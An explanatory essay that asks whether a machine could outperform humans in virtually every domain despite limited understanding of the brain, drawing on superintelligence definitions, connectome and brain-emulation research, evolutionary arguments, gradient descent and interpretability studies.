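# Could a machine be smarter than humans in every way when we do not fully understand the human brain?

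## What would it mean for a machine to be smarter than humans in every way?

Superintelligence is the usual name for a machine, or a group of machines working together, that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest. Nobody has built one. For decades, mainly a few mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers discussed the idea, but it is now part of company plans. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, describes a machine of roughly human ability as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations, and discusses what might come after it.

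Many people think no machine could be smarter than humans in every way, because nobody fully understands the human brain. Whether that is a good reason depends on how people build such machines and on what "smarter" means.

The machines in this debate are mostly neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. The design is loosely based on nerve cells.

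Training automatically adjusts the network's weights until its outputs score well. No person writes the resulting procedure. In Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* (2015), the neuroscientist Christof Koch described a program that receives an image and has its weights shifted slightly depending on whether it identified the face correctly, over what may be trillions of machine cycles.

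A large language model is a neural network that first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT runs on such models.

Researchers compare such systems with each other, or with people, using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends that testers keep the questions private, since a high score means little if the answers were in the training material.

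### The doubt as an argument

A 2024 commentary published by ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, argues that we cannot recreate the entire brain in computer technology while we know so little about how it works. It cites a newly discovered type of brain cell as a sign of how much we still have to learn. The argument has the following steps.

1. Nobody fully understands how the human brain works.
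2. Nobody can build a thing that matches a natural ability, let alone surpasses it, without understanding how that natural ability works.
3. Therefore, until somebody understands the brain, nobody can build a machine that is smarter than humans in every way.

Premise 1 is largely uncontroversial, so the argument depends on premise 2, the claim that building requires understanding. The commentary also refers to *recreating* the brain, while the conclusion is about *surpassing* it. Even if nobody can copy a brain without understanding it, someone might still build a machine that outperforms one. The usual reply to the doubt relies on this difference, pointing out that engineers built vehicles that move faster than anyone can run without needing a theory of how muscles work.

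Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that warns of human extinction from AI, reject premise 2. In *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to their 2025 book, they argue that AI progress so far has needed little understanding of intelligence because developers rely on gradient descent, the standard automatic training method. They add that natural selection produced human intelligence through a process that involved no understanding.

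A more careful version of the doubt does not need premise 2. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued in MIT Technology Review that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045. *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, reconstructs his argument as allowing three routes to the necessary software: understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. He thought all three were too slow. One of his reasons was what he and his co-author Greaves called a "complexity brake": the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be.

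Allen made a forecast about a specific date, and he conceded that there is a route that doesn't require brain science. His case therefore depends on his estimate of the pace of AI research, and AI Impacts judged that the article offered too little support to settle how fast it would move.

Good (1965), who introduced the idea of superintelligence, had some sympathy with the doubters. He wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that to design such a machine "one needs to understand more about the human brain or human thought or both". This is a much weaker form of premise 2, because Good required more understanding rather than complete understanding, and he thought that understanding human thought might be enough without understanding more about the brain.

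Koch wrote in Scientific American that designers are hampered by not knowing what they mean by "intelligence", but he saw no principle that would prevent a machine from becoming more intelligent than any person alive.

### Definitions of superintelligence and AGI

The British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he expected it to design even better machines. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the definition that most writers now use: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Because Bostrom says "virtually all" rather than "all", a machine could meet his definition and still be worse than humans in a few domains.

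Bostrom added, in remarks that *AI as IA* (2025) reproduces, that his definition leaves open how a superintelligence might be built and whether it would have subjective experience. The definition concerns what a machine can do, so a machine that felt nothing could still meet it. The ISACA commentary's complaint that AI systems do not really feel empathy, fear or humour may therefore be true without ruling out superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

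*Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, If Anyone Builds It, 2025) distinguishes "smarter-than-human AI" from "superintelligence". Smarter-than-human AI is clearly better overall than the smartest individual humans at solving problems and working out what is true, though top humans may still be better at a few tasks. Superintelligence is a far higher bar, because no individual or real group of people can compete with it in any practically important domain.

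The most demanding numerical definition comes from Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind. They reserve the word "superintelligence" for a system that, across virtually all tasks, reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology and accumulated culture of 2010. The system must also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, so that it finishes within about a year what would take an entire research field a decade.

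Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a more modest notion, and its definitions also vary. Genewein and colleagues define it as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at a well-educated adult and expressly excludes the combined knowledge and skills of all well-educated adults. A chess program satisfies none of these definitions, however well it plays. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could do nothing but play chess.

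### Three readings of "in every way"

"Smarter than humans in every way" could mean better at every task, better in virtually all the domains that people care about, or better overall. These readings differ far more than they seem to, as even a child's game shows.

A careful player can always force a draw in tic-tac-toe, so no machine will ever beat a careful person at it. *Superintelligent* (Yudkowsky, 2016) makes the same point, that a superintelligence could play the game perfectly and still not win. No machine could therefore be better than humans at every single task. The other two readings still hold, because a machine that draws at tic-tac-toe could be ahead in virtually all important domains, or ahead overall.

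A doubter who takes "every way" to mean every single task therefore wins the argument too easily. The doubter's conclusion is true, but it would still be true if we fully understood the brain.

The obvious repair is to require that the machine never do worse than people and that it do better at something. Yudkowsky includes this requirement by asking for performance that is either well beyond all humans or impossible to improve on. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar formal definition, in which a superhuman machine outperforms the human player in at least one game and no human player outperforms it in any. "Better in every ability", in this sense, is a coherent standard, but a machine fails it if people remain better at even one trivial task.

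Nobody could verify that a machine is smarter than humans in every way by testing it on each skill, because the number of possible skills is infinite. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) points this out and proposes measuring how long a system needs to adapt to a new task instead.

"Better overall", by contrast, can be too easy to satisfy, because an average hides gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues scored systems on ten broad abilities, each worth a tenth of the total. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025 and newer systems have since replaced, scored 57%. It got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Different weights would have changed its score, and it is open to dispute whether abilities add up to a single quantity at all.

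The remaining reading is that the machine is smarter than humans in virtually all domains that people care about. It allows trivial exceptions but does not let strength in one area make up for helplessness in another, so it is the reading on which the doubt is worth arguing about. Its weakness is the choice of domains. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that the party making the claim chooses the set. A company that tests its model on coding, mathematics and exam questions can report that it beat humans on every test, but this is little evidence that the model can run a household or calm a frightened patient.

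### Smarter than whom?

Even if we agree on which domains count, "humans" could mean several things. A machine might work at the level of a competent professional in every field, from tax law to organic chemistry, but above that level in none.

A machine with a professional's skill in every field would outperform the median person almost everywhere, because the median person is not a professional in most fields, but it would fall short of the best specialist in each one. It would also have a wider range than anyone who has ever lived, since no one is a professional in every field. Genewein and colleagues consider such a machine and call it arguably a form of superintelligence, somewhere between AGI and the high bar they set for superintelligence.

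A machine can score above the human median on every mental faculty and still beat fewer than half of people on all of them. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a representative sample of adults, with at least a secondary education, on ten faculties such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, then reporting what share of the sample a machine beats on each. They describe a machine above the median on all ten as matching at least half of the people, which is correct for each faculty taken alone. But it is a different half each time, and someone who loses to the machine in memory may beat it in reasoning. If the faculties were independent of one another, only about one person in a thousand would lose on all ten (one half to the tenth power). People who do well in one faculty tend to do well in others, so the true share would be larger, but still less than half.

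By contrast, if a machine were at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, only one person in a hundred would be better than it at any given faculty, so at most one person in ten would be better at at least one of them.

Beating the best person is harder to establish than beating most people, because a sample is unlikely to contain the best person. Burnell and colleagues note that the uncertainty in a sample's maximum is hard to estimate. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarises an older DeepMind scheme with a different comparison group, the "Levels of AGI" by Morris and colleagues. It ranks a machine against skilled adults, at their 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles, and keeps its top level for machines that outperform every human. Most people cannot translate Finnish at all, so beating the median translator is much better evidence of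 skill than beating the median person.

Organisations set an even higher standard than individuals, since companies design modern airliners and no engineer could design one alone. The imaginary machine that matches professionals at everything might lose to such a company. But if its owners could run thousands of copies that cooperated well, the copies would be something like a company themselves. Genewein and colleagues count a collective of millions of running copies as a single system, which is one reason they compare it with large groups of experts.

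The comparison also depends on which tools people may use. An ordinary player with a free chess program on a phone would beat Deep Blue today, but few would conclude that the player has become smarter than Kasparov. Burnell and colleagues raise the same puzzle about a person with a calculator, and ask testers to give people at least the tools that the machines are expected to use. The problem is worse for superintelligence, because people who may use any tool can never fall behind. They could first build a superintelligence and then let it do the task. Genewein and colleagues avoid this by limiting people to the technology available in 2010.

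They also considered calling a machine superintelligent once it performs about as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. They set this test aside, partly because people might keep contributing for a long time as the AI they work with improves, which would make the test even harder to meet.

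## How much is known about how the human brain works?

Neuroscientists know a great deal about the brain's parts but much less about what the parts do together. They usually sort this knowledge using a scheme from the vision scientists David Marr and Tomaso Poggio. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) summarises the scheme as three levels at which we can understand an information-processing system. The computational level is the problem the system solves. The algorithmic level is the steps the system follows and the way it represents information. The implementation level is the physical parts that carry out those steps.

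When a pocket calculator adds two numbers, the problem is to find their sum, the procedure is to add digit by digit and carry, and the parts are transistors. Someone could list every transistor in the calculator without noticing that it carries digits.

Scientists know the parts of the brain fairly well. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or nerve cells, of which some 16 billion are in the cortex, the folded outer layer. Neurons send brief electrical pulses and pass signals to one another mostly at contact points called synapses. The total number of synapses is less certain, with estimates ranging from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

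We know least about the procedures the brain uses. In one experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers recorded 272 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of five people. The activity of these cells reflected the structure of words before the person spoke them. This shows what information the cells carry, but not how the brain found the word.

*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, describes a gap in our understanding of the brain. Scientists know a lot about single neurons, and anyone can explain that a man went shopping alone because he was angry with his friend, but we know very little about how neurons produce that kind of thought and behavior.

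### Wiring maps

The most visible progress has been in connectomes, which are maps of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. To make one, researchers chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

| Animal | Neurons | Main maps at the level of single synapses |
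|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | Whole nervous system (1986, with about ten datasets since) |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain of a female (2024): 139,255 neurons, 54.5 million synapses. Whole central nervous system of a male (2025): about 166,000 neurons |
| Mouse | about 70 million in the brain | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex (2025), 0.2% of the brain: about 120,000 neurons, 523 million synapses |
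| Human | about 86 billion in the brain | One cubic millimetre of temporal cortex (2024), 0.00007% of the brain: about 16,000 cells, 150 million synapses |

The worm took 15 years. Its mappers traced neurons across printed photographs with coloured pens, and pieced the result together from several animals.

Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues mapped the fly brain through a project called FlyWire (*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, 2024). Software made a first reconstruction from existing images, and then fly laboratories, trained teams and volunteers corrected it online. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that the corrections took 33 person-years. A companion paper sorted the neurons into more than 8,400 types.

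The MICrONS consortium made the mouse map by recording neurons in the living animal before slicing the tissue, so researchers can compare wiring with activity. The map is far from finished, and by January 2025 people had checked and cleaned just over 1,700 axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. The map of the human sample, which surgeons removed during an epilepsy operation, is even less finished, with only 104 fully checked cells in the original release.

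A human brain is about 1.4 million times the size of that sample. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging a whole human brain within a decade would need about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, reports a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, that even for a mouse brain, imaging would cost $200–300 million and manual correction another $7–21 billion.

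The cost of reconstructing a neuron is falling because better software leaves people fewer errors to correct. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it was $16,500 in the original worm project and is roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing the human brain's 86 billion neurons would still cost more than $8 trillion.

The newest wiring maps are of flies. In June 2026 Nature published *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, which maps a fly's brain together with its nerve cord, the counterpart of our spinal cord. Neurons that drive a body part are influenced mostly by sensory neurons in that same part. Long-range circuits link these local loops, and brain regions involved in learning and navigation supervise those circuits. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome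 reveals* presents the result as a challenge to the idea that control of behaviour is centralised. So besides listing the parts of a nervous system, a wiring map can reveal something about how it is organised.

### Why a wiring map is not an explanation

Scientists have had a map of the connections between neurons in the worm C. elegans for decades, but they still can't fully explain how its nervous system works. One reason is that the map leaves out much of what determines a neuron's effect on its neighbours. The electron microscope images used to make such maps show little about which chemicals a neuron releases or which receptors receive them.

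Zanichelli and colleagues describe how Randi and colleagues used light to switch on neurons in the worm one after another and watched how the other neurons in its head responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often did not travel as expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

Two worms of the same age and sex can also differ in as many as 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic connections, and nobody knows how much these differences matter.

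Missing data could explain all of this. Jonas and Kording asked whether neuroscientists' usual methods would be enough to understand the brain if the data were complete. Nobody can check this on a brain, because nobody knows the right answer. So they used the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely, which was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's early games console.

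Another team had already dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting map was in effect a perfect connectome, accurate enough for a simulated chip to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as an animal whose three behaviours were starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They counted a transistor switching on as a neuron firing.

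The researchers also knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like, because computer science students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and either changes a number in one of its registers (small internal stores) or communicates with the outside. It adds numbers using adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. The researchers then tried the standard methods.

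- **Wiring analysis.** An algorithm sorted transistors into several "types" by their connections. Physically the chip has only one type.
- **Damage.** They disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the game still drew its first picture. For 1,560 transistors, all three games failed. For 1,565, nothing changed. For 186, exactly one game failed, which could suggest that there are "Donkey Kong transistors". There are none: these transistors do simple jobs, such as part of an addition.
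- **Tuning.** A few transistors fired at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as some neurons respond to features of an image. The five that the paper displays have no direct role in setting brightness.
- **Correlations.** Pairs of transistors seemed almost independent of each other, while larger groups were strongly coordinated. Neurons show the same pattern.
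- **Regional activity.** Averages over parts of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings. In the chip they were by-products of the computation.
- **Influence between regions.** A statistical test of whether one region's past activity helps predict another's got some links right. In Pitfall it missed the influence of the accumulator, which holds results, on the other registers.
- **Summarising everything at once.** They reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns. Some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, which is correct but says little about how the chip computes.

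The results looked surprisingly like published results about brains, but none of them revealed the cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions. Jonas and Kording concluded that these methods may not lead to an understanding of the brain, however much data neuroscientists collect.

Jonas and Kording urge caution in applying this result to brains, since a brain is analogue, massively parallel and the product of evolution, whereas a small team designed the 6502 in a few years. But most of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand. Its parts are all alike, it does the same thing every time, and the experimenters could record and alter anything in it.

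The experiments are the weaker part of the study. The simulated chip only started its games and never played them, so the experiments missed much of what it can do. Jonas and Kording accept that the damage experiment would have meant more if they had made the chip repeat a single operation. Neuroscientists do try to design tasks that isolate one function, though Jonas and Kording argue that this is extremely hard in a brain. The study is therefore good evidence that data alone do not produce understanding, but weaker evidence that neuroscience as a whole is stuck.

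The simulated chip in "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" started Donkey Kong whether or not anyone could explain how. To build it, people had to know how a transistor behaves and how the transistors connect, but they didn't need to know anything about Donkey Kong. The same might be true of copying a brain, although neurons are far harder to characterise than transistors.

### How well do copies of small brains work?

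A brain emulation is a computer model that copies a particular brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues add that the model must produce this behaviour through the same internal causes as the brain. A chatbot trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make up an answer.

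By this standard, nobody has emulated even a worm. The most complete attempt, BAAIWorm (2024), simulates 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons, in a virtual body with 96 muscles. It reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl towards an attractive chemical, but not the rest of its behaviour. Simeon and colleagues instead trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. Their networks predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds, but do not link it to behaviour. Extending the predictions to roughly two minutes would require recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms.

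The fly results are more impressive. Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a model of more than 127,000 neurons directly from the FlyWire map. They used very simple simulated neurons and adjusted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse. The model's predictions matched experiments in 91% of 164 tests. For example, the researchers could switch on the model's sugar-sensing cells and see whether the right feeding neurons responded.

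That is remarkable for a model with so little biology in it, and it is evidence that wiring explains at least something. But the tests mostly concerned two circuits that biologists already knew well, for feeding and for cleaning the antennae. The model has no body, and its neurons do not fire until something stimulates them. Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 report that praises the result.

Bigger claims have held up less well. In March 2026 a startup, Eon Systems, said it had connected a complete fly brain emulation to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* puts the emulation at over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* notes that Eon combined existing models, and asks how the brain model could control the body when there seemed to be no modelled spinal cord between them. Carboncopies, a group that itself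 promotes brain emulation, calls for agreed definitions and tests of success in *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*. A video of a walking virtual fly is poor evidence of brain emulation, because simple controllers with no brain model can also make one walk.

Computers can already run networks with as many neurons as a human brain. Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, though the simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They had to estimate the connections from brain scans that divide the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, so the network does not reproduce the brain's actual wiring.

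Zanichelli and colleagues see three main obstacles. First, the field has no standard tests of whether an emulation is faithful. Second, nobody knows which biological details a faithful copy needs, and most models leave out slower chemical signals. Third, recording lags behind mapping. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, pulse by pulse. The most recorded at once in a mouse is about a million neurons, roughly 1% of its brain, and they expect that a full recording of a human brain at this level will never be possible.

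Researchers would then have to infer what human neurons do from their structure, which nobody can yet do reliably. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* mentions a first step, a preliminary dataset of both activity and wiring from the same zebrafish larva. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that emulating a human brain will take a few decades. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on the problem, so any such forecast is a guess.

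### Is the missing piece detail or a principle?

Jonas and Kording describe a popular belief among neuroscientists that the field is mainly short of data. Zanichelli and colleagues lean toward this view. They want complete records of wiring, activity and molecules from the same small animals, followed by experiments to find out which details matter.

Others think neuroscience lacks a theory. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) imagines a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She finds that those with a faulty display all have a damaged video card. She correctly concludes that the card is necessary for the display, but she still doesn't know how a computer works. Brown thinks neuroscience is in a similar position because it has found many effects but has no strong standard model of the mechanisms behind them.

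Evidence from the worm does not settle this yet. Researchers have known its wiring for four decades and still cannot fully explain its behaviour, which favours Brown. But they have never measured the electrical properties of most of its neurons, so nobody has tried the experiment with all the details. The two sides may also have different goals, since copying a brain requires detail while explaining one requires principles, and there may be no simple ones. Jonas and Kording note that if the brain is simple, someone may eventually guess the right model and confirm it, but if it isn't, guessing may never produce the right model.

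Some people hold that intelligence cannot be explained at all. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such claims have a terrible record. As late as 1903, the physicist Lord Kelvin thought living things involved a "vital principle" beyond physics and chemistry. They also argue that intelligence has regularities. Much the same genes gave us brains that chipped handaxes and brains that designed nuclear reactors, which would be strange if every task needed its own trick. People are also predictable, and your mother can forecast your behaviour better than the best formal model of a brain can. Some of the theory of intelligence already exists, such as mathematical accounts of what makes one hypothesis simpler than another.

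These arguments make it hard to believe that nothing about intelligence can be explained, but they don't show that a person could ever grasp the whole explanation. A mother can predict what her child will do without being able to say how, and a pattern can be real but too complicated to write down usefully. Yudkowsky and Soares say ChatGPT might remain hard for scientists to understand even after decades of study. But people built ChatGPT without fully understanding it, so even if human intelligence were beyond explanation, a doubter would still have to show that people can't build what they can't explain.

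## Can people build an intelligence that they do not understand?

Natural selection produced human intelligence through a process that involved no understanding. Genes vary by chance, and animals whose genes help them survive tend to leave more offspring. Over hundreds of millions of years, this led to brains that can do algebra. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this example in their short reply on If Anyone Builds It. Anyone who thinks people must understand intelligence to build it has to explain why people could not set up a similarly blind process.

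### Was human intelligence a lucky accident?

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers drew a stronger conclusion from evolution. They argued that since evolution produced human-level intelligence, engineers will probably do the same before long.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out a flaw in this argument. Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces it. The intelligent inhabitants of that planet would see that evolution had succeeded, just as we do, and the other planets would have nobody to observe that it had failed. So we can't infer from our own evolution whether intelligence evolves easily or almost never. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

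The objection weakens the forecast that people will build such an intelligence more than the claim that it is possible in principle. Even if human intelligence was a freak accident, it arose without anybody understanding it. But a method that works on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is useless to an engineer, so the forecast depends on how likely intelligence was to evolve.

Shulman and Bostrom's reply depends on how we should reason from our own existence, which philosophers dispute. According to the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist. If intelligence evolves easily, there are vastly more observers like us, so this assumption makes easy evolution overwhelmingly likely. Shulman and Bostrom concede that some people will object to settling a question about biology with almost no evidence from biology. The assumption also has other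 strange results, such as that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us has to become certain that we live in one.

The rival Self-Sampling Assumption is that you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who actually exist in some relevant group. Every evolved observer finds that its own ancestors evolved intelligence, so on this view our existence is no evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve. But this selection effect only guarantees that each necessary innovation appeared once, in the line that led to us. If a similar innovation also appeared separately in other animals, that is evidence that it was not too hard to evolve.

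The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* reports that crows and parrots match chimpanzees in cognitive ability, although their brains weigh between 1 and 25 grams and chimpanzee brains weigh around 400 grams.

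Getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal therefore probably did not take extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom admit that this does not show that the steps before and after were likely, because nervous systems evolved only once and no other living species has reached the human level. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* also questions the popular idea that different lineages separately evolved the same kind of general-purpose intelligence.

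The timing of our evolution is another clue. If burglars each have one hour to open several locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed, then even a lock that would normally take a million years must have opened within the hour in every case we hear about. In those cases, the very hard locks will all have taken about equally long on average, and about the same amount of time will be left at the end. Earth will probably stay habitable for roughly another billion years, and this leftover time suggests how many "hard steps", the equivalent of very hard locks, there were in our evolution. If there were n of them, the last should fall on average n/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable period. Four steps would put humans at four fifths, which is about where we are.

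This reasoning rules out hundreds of lucky steps. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But the reasoning cannot show how unlikely any single step was, because the burglars' reports would look the same whether a lock took ten hours on average or a million years.

Researchers still disagree about the number of steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been none, though they do not claim to have refuted the model. On their account, humans appeared late because Earth's surface took billions of years to become suitable for them, and humans may look unique only because they drove similar species to extinction. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*,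 defends two or three steps, one of which is the combination of traits that separates humans from their close animal relatives. He sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. If Watson is right, the step AI developers would most like to reproduce, from clever animal to human, was a lucky one.

Even if evolution needed little luck to produce intelligence, nobody can simply replay it. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10¹⁶. Engineers could leave out much of natural selection, since much of it acted on traits like resistance to parasites, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation by 5 orders of magnitude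 or 25.

The evolutionary argument still shows that intelligence can arise without anyone understanding it, and it provides some evidence that intelligence isn't extremely hard to find. Whether people can find it depends on their methods, and the method behind today's AI is much faster than mutation and selection.

### How gradient descent works

Gradient descent repeatedly changes each number in a network slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The smallest possible network has one number, a weight w, and predicts y by multiplying x by w. Suppose it has a single training example, in which x is 2 and y should be 6.

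We start with a guess, w = 1. The network predicts 2, which is 4 too low, so the squared error is 16. The gradient is how fast the error changes as w changes. Here the error is (2w − 6)², so the gradient is 8w − 24, which is −16 at w = 1. The minus sign means that raising w lowers the error. We multiply the gradient by a small step size, say 0.1, and subtract the result from w, which gives 1 + 1.6 = 2.6. Then we repeat these steps with the new w.

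| Step | w | Prediction | Squared error | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 16 | −16 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 0.64 | −3.2 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 5.84 | 0.0256 | −0.64 |
| 3 | 2.984 | 5.968 | 0.001 | −0.128 |

The weight approaches 3, although no one divided 6 by 2. A person who had never heard of division could find the answer this way, but would still need to choose a sensible step size. With a step of 0.3, w would jump from 1 to 5.8, the error would rise to about 31, and further steps would make it worse.

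A large language model has billions of weights. For each one, the computer calculates how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. It does this efficiently by working backwards through the layers from the output, a method called backpropagation. It then adjusts all the weights at once and moves on to the next batch of text. The error depends on the probability the network assigned to the word (strictly, the fragment of text) that actually came next. It is usually the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 50% gives an error of about 0.69, and 1% gives about 4.6.

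A network with one weight is easy to understand, because w = 3 means "multiply by three". But when a network has billions of weights, many very different settings give a low error, and a single weight means almost nothing on its own. So the makers can look up every number in the finished network and still not know how it works.

The makers of a neural network choose its architecture (the arrangement of units and layers), its training data, and its objective (the rule for calculating the error). They also set the step size and decide how long to train. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Building a neural network therefore requires understanding, but mostly of how to make training work.

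### A procedure that nobody designed

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a small network had learned. Its task was modular addition, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. The count starts again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

The researchers trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the kind of network behind chatbots, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. They went through this set 40,000 times and used weight decay, which pulls the network's weights towards zero during training. They didn't build any trigonometry into the network, but it learned to add using trigonometry.

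Adding angles on a clock face gives the same result as adding hours. Nine o'clock is at 270 degrees and five o'clock is at 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, and 60 degrees is two o'clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is also two o'clock. The network does something similar in four steps.

1. It converts each input, a and b, into a point on a circle. The coordinates of the point for a are cos(fa) and sin(fa), where f is a frequency that sets how far around the circle each number is from the next.
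2. It combines the two points into a point for the sum. For this it uses identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(f(a + b)) = cos(fa)cos(fb) − sin(fa)sin(fb).
3. For each possible answer c, it calculates cos(f(a + b − c)). This has its highest value, 1, when c is the right answer.
4. It does this at five different frequencies and adds the results. At any one frequency, the closest wrong answer would score about 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. But an answer that is nearly right at one frequency is usually far off at another, so the correct answer gets the highest total.

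Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by interfering with the network. The network did no better than guessing when they removed the five frequencies, and slightly better than before when they removed the other 95%. They also replaced the network's outputs with values calculated from the cosine formula, and its error on new pairs went down.

Training networks on the same task does not always produce the same procedure. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues found transformers learn modular addition in one of two ways. One resembles reading a clock. The other, which they called "Pizza", was unfamiliar, although researchers could still make sense of it. So the makers of such a network choose its task but may not know which solution it will learn.

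Modular addition is a toy problem, and the network solved it with trigonometric identities that were already in textbooks. A method nobody had thought of would have been harder to recognise. Still, the network shows that training can produce a working procedure that no person wrote, and that people can explain it later, as they did with engines and aircraft.

### What researchers can explain in large models

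Large language models are much harder to explain, partly because a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to get around this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight language model that Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a substitute model with 30 million "features", many of which correspond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or the intention to name a capital city. For a particular prompt, they could then trace which features influenced which others, and check the result by altering activity inside the original model.

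In one test, researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" led to the answer, Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step rather than only recalling a memorised answer, although the researchers found that it also used a shortcut.

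They also found that the model sometimes plans a rhyme before it writes the line, even though it produces one word at a time. When the first line of a poem ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, and these influenced the words that led up to the rhyme. The researchers found such planning in about half of the poems they examined.

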